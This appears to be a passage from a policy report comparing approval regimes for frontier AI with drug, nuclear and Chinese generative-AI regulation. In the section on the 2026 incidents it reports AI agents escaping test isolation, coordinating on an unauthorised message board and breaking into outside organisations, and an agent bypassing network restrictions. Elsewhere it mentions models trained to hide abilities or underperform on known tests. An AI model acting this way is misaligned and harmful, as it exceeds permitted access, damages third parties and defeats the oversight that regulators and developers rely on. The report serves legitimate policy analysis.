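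FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that the procedure becomes less valuable each time the FDA rescinds an agreement, especially when the trial is nearly complete. BIO (2016), a biotechnology trade association, asked the FDA to explain more fully what counts as a "substantial scientific issue". The request was reasonable, but no definition would have helped Amarin much, because three large trials that undermine the endpoint would count as such an issue under almost any definition.

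### Would the method suit frontier AI?

Carpenter and Ezell ask which conditions drug approval depends on and whether they exist for frontier AI. They conclude that these conditions may not exist yet, but they do not think the obstacles are permanent.

One difference from medicine is that an AI model is less stable than a molecule. The FDA can learn about rare side effects by pooling the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug. An AI regulator could not be sure that an incident with one version of a model revealed anything about another version.

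A regulator could solve part of this problem by approving a specified combination of weights, safeguards and harness. Developers can copy weights exactly, so the model they sell can match the one tested. Pooling users' experience is harder. If a thousand businesses add their own tools to a model, their incident reports describe a thousand slightly different products, and the regulator would at least need each report to list the version and the tools. Carpenter and Ezell add that these businesses often lack the expertise and access to test a model themselves. In medicine, professional standards for doctors and the threat of lawsuits help control how people use a drug after approval.

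Carpenter and Ezell give more weight to the problem of measuring risk. Drug regulators usually know what could go wrong. They know how to look for liver damage, for example, and what tends to happen to patients who have it. With AI, experts may be able to name a harm but not its probability, a situation that the economist Frank Knight distinguished from ordinary risk in 1921. They may also fail to think of the harm at all. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, tends to cover only what the attackers have imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators similarly tested institutions against falls in house prices that were too mild.

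Some of the counting is easier with AI than with drugs. A developer can run a simulated attack 200 times in a few days, whereas a drug company has to recruit 200 patients and wait. Estimating harm from the success rate is harder, because nobody knows how many more real break-ins would follow if a model's success rate rose from 5 to 15 per cent. ANCHOR likewise measured a drug's effect on triglycerides, not heart attacks, but researchers could measure the effect on heart attacks in REDUCE-IT. An AI regulator could not release a dangerous model in half the country and compare the number of attacks. It would have to rely on incident reports and exercises, which are weaker evidence. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against overreacting to this uncertainty, since being able to imagine a catastrophe does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

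Another difficulty is that an AI model can harm people who have never used it, for example through a cyberattack. A drug mostly endangers the people who take it, so in a trial the people it might injure have generally consented and doctors are watching them. This difference makes staged release less informative than staged trials. Suppose the developer in the invented example first offers its model to 50 vetted security firms, as a rough equivalent of phase 2. Three months without reported misuse would reveal little about the risk of misuse, because the vetting would have kept out the criminals the regulator was worried about. The release could still reveal accidents and unexpected skills.

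Some medical products can also cause harms that spread, since certain biological products can transmit disease, but specialists know many of the warning signs. With AI, the harm could also come from a model developed under looser rules abroad. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common rules between countries matter more for AI than for medicines. They cite Europe as an encouraging precedent, because it long had looser drug approval than the United States but tightened its rules instead of pulling American standards down.

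Approval also depends on officials being able to see what companies are doing. A company can hardly keep a drug trial secret, because it involves hospitals, outside researchers and patients, but a developer can test a model overnight on its own servers without anyone outside knowing. Training is easier to detect because a frontier model needs so much computing power, and supervision is more practical because few companies can afford that much. If cheaper methods allowed many small groups to build such models, that advantage would disappear.

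In Carpenter and Ezell's view, approval could work if officials could identify the products and the companies, measure the risks, observe the testing and catch anyone who released a model without permission. They expect governments to learn how to do this partly through lighter rules. In 1906 the US government could remove dangerous medicines from the market but could not veto most new ones. It gained that veto in the 1930s and began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell admit that a gradual approach is seriously risky, because the worst harm might come before the regulator has learned enough to prevent it. *Certified Safe* is more favourable to approval but also recommends that governments take several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models.

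Registering test protocols could be one of the lighter rules. A government could require it before it had any power to refuse a release.

### A registered protocol for the invented model

The developer in the invented example would settle its main test later than under aviation's rules. The FDA generally expects a company to have discussed its earlier results before agreeing the large trial. The nearest equivalent for the developer is a pilot test on a checkpoint. Suppose it runs the pilot in April and submits a protocol on 1 May. A 45-day review would end on 15 June, about two weeks before training does. The protocol might contain these terms:

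- **Model:** the finished weights, with a digital fingerprint so that nobody can substitute another version.
- **Method:** 200 runs of the simulated network attack, up to ten hours each, with safeguards off and a named version of the harness.
- **Primary endpoint:** the share of runs in which the model takes control of the network.
- **Criterion:** fewer than 1 success in 10.
- **Crashes:** testers repeat a run that crashes, and count it as a success if it crashes again.

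The last term could decide the result, even though it looks trivial. Suppose the model succeeds in 19 runs, fails in 161, and crashes twice in each of the other 20. Counting crashes as failures gives a success rate of 19 out of 200, or 9.5 per cent, and the model passes. Leaving them out gives 19 out of 180, or 10.6 per cent, and the model fails. If the rule were still open in July, each side would find good reasons for the version that suited it. Under the strict rule they registered in June, which counts crashes as successes, the result is 39 out of 200, and the developer has to fix the crashes or accept the failure.

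The regulator also needs to know about every attempt. A model with a true success rate of 12 per cent has about a 16 per cent chance of passing a single test of 200 runs. If the developer could secretly run the test five times and submit the best result, the chance would rise to nearly 60 per cent. The regulator should therefore run the test itself or watch it, and the register should show any later changes. The register could follow the example of REDUCE-IT, whose public file, *Evaluation of the Effect of AMR101 on Cardiovascular Health and Mortality* (2016), contains the original protocol of August 2011, two dated amendments and a summary of what changed.

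Regulators could not safely disclose every detail of an AI test in advance, as they can with a drug trial. A drug company gains little by knowing the endpoint early, because it cannot alter the molecule to suit the trial without starting again. But an AI developer could train its model to do badly on the particular network in the protocol while leaving it dangerous elsewhere. The protocol should therefore describe only the type of network, and the regulator should keep the actual network secret until the test.

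If the model passed, the regulator could still refuse approval, for example because testers had found another dangerous skill or the developer had guarded the weights badly. But the regulator could not complain in August that 200 runs were too few or that the network should have been harder.

That promise means little unless the reopening condition is narrow. The regulator might reserve the right to set the result aside only if evidence that emerged after testing began showed that the simulated attack poorly predicted real ones, or if the developer had withheld relevant facts. Suppose that in late July criminals use another company's model in a serious break-in, although that model succeeded in only 4 per cent of runs on the same test. The developer would object, as Amarin did, that its product was different. The protocol should specify in advance whether evidence about other companies' models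 counts. It probably should count, because it casts doubt on the test used for all the models.

The protocol could improve on the ANCHOR procedure by requiring the regulator to notify the developer of such evidence within a week, and by sending any appeal to experts outside the agency. It should also name a reserve test, which the regulator would build in advance. Amarin waited about five years after the rescission for the results that won it approval. With a reserve test ready, the developer might lose only a few weeks, so it could accept a somewhat broader reopening condition than a drug company would.

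## Requiring approval before training as well as before release

In the invented example, the developer did not need permission to start training in January or to let its staff use the finished model in July. A drug company needs approval earlier, because it must get investigational status from the FDA before it gives a new drug to anyone. Some researchers and politicians want similar approval gates for AI, which a developer could not pass without sign-off, including one before training begins.

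One argument for requiring approval before training is that a model can do harm before release. Thieves can copy its weights as soon as they are worth stealing, staff can misuse it, and it can damage outside computers during a test. The other argument is that an official who first sees a model after the company has spent heavily on training it will find it hard to refuse permission, especially over something the company could have changed cheaply a year earlier. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million, and cited a forecast of $1 billion by 2027.

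### The incidents of 2026

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An agent is a model set up to work through a long task by itself, using tools.) According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

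At the end of that month, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models, including one for internal use, had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after one of its agents got past network restrictions during the run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

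A regulator that could only approve or block general release would have had no say over these activities. It might even have caused more of them, since a developer seeking approval has to run dangerous tests to satisfy it.

It is less clear that requiring approval before training would have prevented the break-ins. The weaknesses seem to have been in how the companies set up their tests. The companies' own specialists overlooked them, and an official reading a training plan months earlier could easily have done the same. The incidents make a better case for requiring approval just before any test in which a model has tools and might reach a network, with an independent check that the isolation works.

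OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training runs cover approvals, audits, pausing and the ability to roll a run back.

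These reviews suggest that checks before release are practical, since OpenAI, a leading developer, has adopted them while continuing to build models. The company concedes that they slow its releases, and it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The weights of a model it holds back also remain on its servers, where a thief could still reach them.

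### The two-step nuclear licence

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and later an operating licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission, and from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could issue the permit while some safety questions were still open. The company had to describe the research that would answer those questions, and the regulator had to be reasonably confident that they would be answered before the plant was complete. The permit approved a design feature only if the company had requested that approval and the permit recorded it.

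Legally, this left the regulator free to refuse the operating licence, but critics doubted that it would feel free to do so. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission permitted the construction of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers thought there was too little evidence that the reactor could run safely there. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the company would still have to prove the reactor safe before operating it. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was injured.

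His objection applies to training licences too, because approving training can make it harder to refuse release later. An official who lets a company spend $1 billion on training shares some responsibility for the money, and may be more reluctant to refuse release than an official who was never involved.

Companies had the opposite complaint, that the second step exposed them to new requirements and delays after they had paid for the plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC added requirements for reactors already under construction. Builders finished a reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1986, but it did not receive its full-power licence until 1990, after a long dispute over evacuation plans for the surrounding area. One of the reactor's owners went bankrupt during the wait.

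### Settling the design before construction

In 1989 the NRC added a second route, known as Part 52, meant to settle most safety questions before a company spent heavily on construction. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design and can separately approve a site. A company that wants to build the certified design applies for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out, with acceptance criteria for each. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC must find that the plant meets those criteria. Opponents can then argue that the plant falls short of the criteria, but they generally cannot reopen the question of whether the design is good enough.

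The regulator pays for this certainty with some of its freedom. As issued in 1989, Part 52 let the NRC impose new requirements on a certified design on only two grounds: to make it comply with the rules in force when the NRC certified it, or to ensure adequate protection of the public. An improvement that was merely sensible would not qualify. (Later versions added grounds, and changes to licensed reactors have their own rules.)

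The certainty did not make construction quick. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first new reactor completed under a combined licence, received the licence in 2012 and entered commercial service in 2023, about seven years late. Construction problems and the bankruptcy of its designer, Westinghouse, caused much of the delay.

Under a combined licence for AI, the regulator would promise before training that the developer could release its model if the model passed a fixed list of tests. If testers found an unexpected skill before release, the regulator could act only by showing that the public would otherwise lack adequate protection. The NRC could accept such a limit because engineers can predict most of a reactor's behaviour from its design. But a model's architecture, training data and computing power give only a rough idea of whether it will be able to break into a network.

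The older two-step licence suits AI better. The first step can settle where and how the developer trains the model, leaving the finished model to be judged in the second. The law should state that permission to train implies nothing about release. To meet Douglas's objection, it could also assign the two decisions to different officials.

### The four gates in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, is the most detailed plan of this kind for frontier AI. It proposes a new federal agency, perhaps within the Department of Energy, and four approval gates between the first idea for a model and its use.

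| Gate | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the formal process | The computing power it plans to use | Whether the scheme covers the project |
| Before training | Design, schedule, forecasts, safety measures and site security | Whether training may start |
| After training | The finished model, with the agreed requirements and test plan | Whether formal testing may start |
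| Before deployment | Test results and the arguments based on them | Whether, and on what conditions, the developer may deploy the model |

The scheme covers any model whose training would use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure computing power. This includes the long first phase of training and later refinements. In 2024 that threshold would have excluded every existing model. The regulator could also include a project slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design or unusual projected capabilities. For most projects above the threshold, a board of officials and independent experts would judge the evidence at each approval stage.

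The application to train has five parts. The developer describes the model, its training data and its planned uses, then gives a schedule with the computing power each stage will need. It forecasts the model's performance at various checkpoints, giving a range and the reasoning for each forecast. It proposes safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one it expects. Finally, it shows that every site holding the model is secure against the attackers likely to target it. A data centre that could keep out an ordinary criminal gang might not qualify for a model that a foreign intelligence service would try to steal.

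During training, the regulator inspects the sites and compares the checkpoints with the forecasts. The two sides are still writing the requirements at this point, so if a checkpoint suggested that the model would be able to navigate the internet by itself, the regulator could require it to obey robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access.

The fourth gate applies to a company's own staff as well as the public, because the scheme counts internal use as deployment. But formal testing comes before that gate, and the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. *Certified Safe* recommends isolated environments for dangerous experiments. After 2026, a regulator using the scheme would have good reason to check that isolation when it approves the test plan.

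The same board would decide at every gate up to the final certificate, so it would not have to learn about the model twice, but it would face the pressure that Douglas described. Under the plan, the government could also start by requiring approval only before release, then add the training gate when models become more attractive to thieves.

### Problems that remain

*Certified Safe* lists 13 challenges to its scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on them. The first is secret deployment. A company could train a model under supervision and then let its engineers use it without telling the regulator, or show the regulator one version and sell another. Developers can also train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. The plan relies partly on technical checks of a model's identity and partly on whistleblowers,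 since a Volkswagen employee exposed the company's cheating on diesel emissions tests after regulators had heard false explanations for a long time.

The plan rates illegal training as only a "shallow" problem because the computing power it needs is hard to hide. That is one of the better arguments for requiring approval before training, since the start of training may be the last time outsiders can easily see what a company is doing.

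Two of the other deep problems concern the final tests. Regulators have to list every requirement that a safe model must meet, and then find experiments that reliably show whether it does. Even a list of every harm could miss a danger that arises from several minor faults together. Requiring approval before training solves neither problem, but it gives the regulator more time to work on them.

The computing threshold causes the fourth. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would escape the scheme. The plan also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities the threshold implied in 2024 would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million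 by 2028. The regulator would have to either miss such models or lower the threshold and apply a process designed for a few giant companies to many small ones.

This undermines the plan's treatment of the number of firms as another shallow problem. Only a few companies will be able to afford the most advanced models, but many more could afford models a few years behind, which may still be dangerous.

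The last serious problem is delay, which could lose the United States its lead in AI. *Certified Safe* cites nuclear power as an industry that approval held back, although it notes that slow growth in electricity generation may also explain the decline. Requiring approval at more stages creates more chances for delay, particularly if the agency is short of experts. The plan leaves open how severe that shortage would be. It reports that only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government, whereas the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, pilots and other specialists. An AI regulator would have far fewer projects to review, but each training application would need reviewers who could judge whether its forecasts were sound.

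### What a regulator can judge before training

The obvious objection to requiring approval before training is that there is no model to test yet. Even the finished model may be impossible to certify. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column from August 2026, compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s and notes that safety tests depend on knowledge from past mistakes. The columnist adds that anyone who fears losing control of AI cannot accept learning from mistakes.

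The objection is right about the finished model, because a regulator that demanded proof of its safety before training would either reject every applicant or accept guesswork.

But much of what matters during training exists before training starts. Inspectors can examine the data centre, find out who will have access to the weights and hire hackers to attack the security. They can ask the developer to stop a practice run, which would show whether the shutdown procedure works and who has the authority to use it. They can also test whether the training system is isolated by having the developer's previous model try to escape from it. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. An older model might miss a weakness that the new one would find, so a pass would be some evidence of safety but no guarantee.

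Once training is under way, the regulator can check the developer's forecasts against results. Suppose the developer in the example predicts in January that a checkpoint saved on 1 April will succeed in 1 to 4 per cent of simulated attacks. The checkpoint then succeeds in 18 runs out of 200, or 9 per cent. If its true success rate were 4 per cent, a result that high would happen by luck only about one time in 800, so the forecast was probably wrong. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts, and the regulator could demand stronger security or pause the training if the revised forecasts were far above the original ones.

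A developer could try to protect itself by forecasting a range as wide as 1 to 40 per cent. The scheme discourages this by tying security requirements to the forecast, so a company that predicts a highly capable model has to pay for stronger security. The incentive to give a narrower range would be strongest if the regulator always based the requirements on the top of the range.

Forecasts are least reliable for skills that nobody has thought of. Researchers can predict a model's general performance from its computing power fairly well, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that particular abilities may appear without warning. Regular tests would catch some of them in April instead of July. They would miss any skill that had no test, and the safety measures would then have to contain a danger that nobody had identified. The plan therefore includes stronger measures than the forecast alone would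 justify.

Approval before training works best as permission to carry out a hazardous activity. A regulator can inspect a developer's safeguards without knowing what the model will be able to do, just as a government can inspect a laboratory without knowing what its chemists will discover.

### Proposals for the United States

Most American proposals would apply controls at release, and several would give regulators no real power to block it. In 2023 two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, proposed a licensing system that would require risk management, testing before deployment and incident reports. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is weaker. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over information on request, including the weights. A developer that refused could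 not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. But the bill sets no minimum test result, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly. The bill includes the compulsory testing in Carpenter and Ezell's definition of an approval regime, but not the veto.

A later bill to create an AI Safety Board provided for access to models 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in the June executive order. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September 2026. Extra time helps testers, but access alone does not give the government a veto.

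Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released a much broader plan two days later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter and have to renew it every 10 years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. The plan is an outline, not yet a bill, and does not define an AI company.

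The first approval Jayapal proposes is for the company rather than the training run. A ten-year charter cannot cover much about models nobody has designed yet, but it could settle matters that change little from one model to the next, such as the shutdown system. Requiring a vote in Congress for each large company seems a poor way to do this, because the vote could easily depend on the company's political friends or on the charter's unrelated conditions about retail businesses and union seats on the board.

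*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, is closer to *Certified Safe*. It proposes that governments require a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and the developer would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down. Large data centres and applications that use a licensed model would need separate licences. Applications that did not significantly improve the model's capabilities would be approved automatically.

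ControlAI's lower threshold would only delay the problem of more efficient training. At the rate of improvement that *Certified Safe* cites, lowering the threshold tenfold would delay it by a little over two years. The data-centre licence would apply to much less computing power, starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre of that size would need about three years of continuous work to reach 10²⁵ operations. The licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a frontier model in any practical time on their own, although a developer could combine several of them.

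The brief would also ban AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models already write their own internal code, so the ban could outlaw some of what companies already do. A regulator would have to define the banned activity much more precisely before it could refuse a licence for it.

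Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, the decision would still be made at release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports that the company wants compulsory testing, review by outside experts and a government role in blocking or discouraging the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The government would have a veto only if it could block deployment.

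Anthropic would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The financial test would keep small companies exempt as training becomes cheaper, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but in December AP found no consensus on what a law should contain. President Trump has also resisted anything that might slow the industry. AP lists the leading proposals as safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules, and some lawmakers also want a way to switch systems off. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework relies on independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

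AP's list does not include permission to train. A smaller measure would require outside experts to check that any dangerous test is properly isolated before it starts. That requirement would have applied directly to the tests that led to the July break-in, while a longer wait before release would not have.

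## Publishing one test for every provider, as in China

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public can read the pass marks in a national standard. The pass marks are the same for every provider, whereas an aircraft maker or a drug company negotiates some of its terms of approval with the regulator.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the underlying rules, the Interim Measures, in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. As translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, their stated purposes include the "healthy development and standardised application" of generative AI, national security and the protection of people's rights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration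 Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), the final text softened several duties in the April draft and gave "equal importance to development and security". The technical standard's drafters argue that China urgently needs minimum safety standards because generative AI has spread through daily life and brought many new risks.

Under common criteria, a small company without government contacts also has to meet the same pass marks as Alibaba, and officials cannot raise the mark for one firm alone. The regulator doesn't have to write new criteria for each applicant, which matters when hundreds apply every year.

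### From self-assessment to a filing number

Under Article 17 of the Measures, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This category is broad in practice, and even a voice assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars has gone through the procedure, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

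The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. The first detailed instructions came in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The company marked each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and attached evidence. It could use a different safety measure if it proved that the effect was the same, much as an aircraft maker can ask for a finding of equivalent safety. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report, which went in with the filing. A report could conclude that the service only partly met the requirements, but the document did not specify what officials would do with such a filing.

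*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, describes the next steps. The provincial cyberspace office sends the filing to the national office, which publishes a filing number if the service passes.

In practice, this filing seems to work much like approval, though the law is less clear. The Guangzhou guide calls the procedure for large models a filing for going online, and Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide from 2026, treats it as a step to complete before normal operation. But the Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and Article 17 mentions no government decision. It refers to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to 10 working days after its service starts. The main difference from approval is that Article 17 neither gives grounds for refusal nor guarantees a filing number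 to a company that passes, so the published pass marks may bind officials less than they bind companies.

A company that builds on somebody else's filed model can usually register its product instead, which is simpler than filing. Suppose an insurer adds a filed chatbot model to its public app through a programming interface. The insurer registers the app with the local cyberspace office, explaining who runs it, which model it uses, what it does and how the insurer will handle safety. It doesn't have to account for the model's training data again. The app must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

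The insurer cannot use this route if the underlying model has no filing. It might also have to file if it retrains the model heavily enough to produce a model of its own. Many foreign companies use a Chinese model that already has a filing number, but Siemens filed a model itself in December 2025. The Measures do not cover tools that only a company's own staff can use. Lawyers disagree about whether services sold to other businesses are covered, because the Measures do not define "the public".

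Officials enforce the procedure. Mondaq describes a company that assumed its supplier's filing covered its own app, until a local inspection found that it didn't. In April 2026 the national office made missing filings and registrations a priority of an enforcement campaign. The campaign's first stage dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, although that total includes other kinds of violation. App stores can also act as enforcers. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by the lawyers 解 and 赵, reports that a leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, citing missing permits under earlier rules.

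### The numbers in the standard

The government issued the version now in force, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It is based on TC260-003 and keeps that document's main numbers. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its stated uses include filing, registration and testing. The table gives the main tests as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

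| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of each type | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a set of at least 2,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable in each check |
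| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the state, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice. The set of risky questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others.

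The two refusal tests work well together because a model that passed the first by refusing everything would fail the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history as well as gender and health. A regulator elsewhere could pair its tests the same way, for example by checking that a model refuses to help a burglar but still helps a locksmith.

The provider scores the model's output before any separate filter screens it, so refusal training counts towards the 90 per cent but outside classifiers do not.

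With a sample of 1,000 questions, lucky passes are rare. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88 per cent would reach 90 per cent only about 3 times in 100. But the pass mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. If 50 questions in a set of 2,000 concerned terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that got every one wrong could still score 97.5 per cent. Averaging may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would need its own pass mark.

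The 2025 standard is also looser in form than its predecessor. The 90 per cent mark and the 5 per cent limit on bad data are in the main text, but the refusal rates and the sampling of training data, which TC260-003 stated as requirements, have moved to an appendix of reference methods. CSET's editor questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

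### Companies that write their own questions

Every provider has the same pass mark, but each writes its own questions and its own rules for judging the answers. What a score means therefore depends largely on the company being tested. For example, two companies could disagree about whether the same answer harms "the national image", one of the listed risks, and both could still report 90 per cent.

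The standard also encourages training to the test. One measure it suggests is to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. It does not require providers to keep those questions out of the final assessment. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 98 per cent of the questions it has trained on and 80 per cent of new ones. It would be expected to reach 90 per cent overall as long as no more than about 44 per cent of the sample was new. Providers must update the questions at least once a month, which helps, but the standard does not specify how many to replace.

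How much this inflates real scores is unknown, because the regulator's announcements include the number of filings but no test results. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and state bodies. The companies' involvement probably made the tests practical to run. It also gave them a say in the tests they have to pass, though the list of drafters does not show who proposed which clause.

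Training to the test does less damage here than in a test of dangerous skills. If a company trains its model on thousands of forbidden topics and the model stops producing forbidden text, the regulator gets most of what it wanted. But a model that has learned to refuse 500 known questions about malware can still write malware, and a user may get it to do so by phrasing the request in a new way. In a test of dangerous skills, the regulator should therefore keep the final questions secret, like the simulated network in the registered protocol.

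### Volume, waiting times and updates

By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and local offices had registered 435 applications built on filed models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count neither models nor companies.

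In September and October, 133 services completed their filings, or more than two a day. The FAA has been far slower to issue criteria for air taxis. The comparison favors China, since a car's voice assistant is much easier to assess than a new kind of aircraft, but it still suggests that a common test lets a regulator handle many filings.

The standard sets no deadline for officials, and the announcement gives no waiting times. One clue is the filing number of Apple's AI service for iPhones, which completed its filing on 8 July 2026. The number, given in IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the date Apple applied, the filing took nearly 13 months. They might mean something else, and a foreign company putting AI on phones is not a typical applicant. The case does show that publishing the criteria early does not guarantee a quick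 decision or a predictable date.

When a company updates a filed model, Article 17 requires it to report changes to its filing. The standard also requires a plan for managing updates and a new in-house assessment after each "important" update, but it does not define "important". An assessor later checks that the company has kept records of these assessments. Mondaq's guide suggests that new prompts or a connected database usually don't require a new filing, whereas substantial retraining may, but the public rules set no numerical threshold.

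Companies therefore probably handle most updates internally, without changing their filings. In September and October 2026, only one service changed its filing details, out of well over a thousand with filings. Apple's iPhone listing for Alibaba's Qwen model gives a filing number ending in 20230901, apparently a date in 2023, and Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen since then. A service seems to keep its filing number for years while the model behind it changes. This keeps the system workable, but a user who looks up the number cannot tell which version was tested.

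### What the tests leave out

The Chinese tests mainly measure what a model writes and barely cover dangerous capabilities. TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it included no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard drops the warning. A provider could still include a question about bomb-making under terrorism or national security, and a refusal would count as a pass. No part of the assessment gives the model tools and measures what it can do with them.

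The developer in the invented example would find this system very predictable. It could read every pass mark on 1 January, write its questions in the spring, test the finished model in July and file the results. Those results would not show whether the model can break into a network. In December the developer would decide for itself whether the new scanning tool was an important update. Even if it repeated the whole assessment, the score might barely change, because a better network scanner has little effect on what the model writes about history or religion.

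China can publish its criteria early because most of them come from laws and political limits that are older than the models. A slogan stays forbidden however capable the model that writes it, so the drafters could keep the 90 per cent mark from 2024 while the models improved greatly. No older law or political limit sets how much help with cyberattacks a model may give. For refusals, training data and complaints, a frontier AI regulator could reasonably copy the Chinese method and publish one set of requirements for every provider.

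## Government testing by agreement, without published criteria

The US government also examines frontier models before release, but unlike China it has not published what results it wants to see. Companies hand over their models by agreement, and no law requires them to wait for permission.

The case for keeping the tests secret is strongest where they involve national security. To find out whether a model could break into a power company's network, testers need realistic targets, and the most realistic ones contain weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet. Publishing the test would point attackers to those weaknesses. The agencies that know most about foreign hackers, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), also keep much of that knowledge classified.

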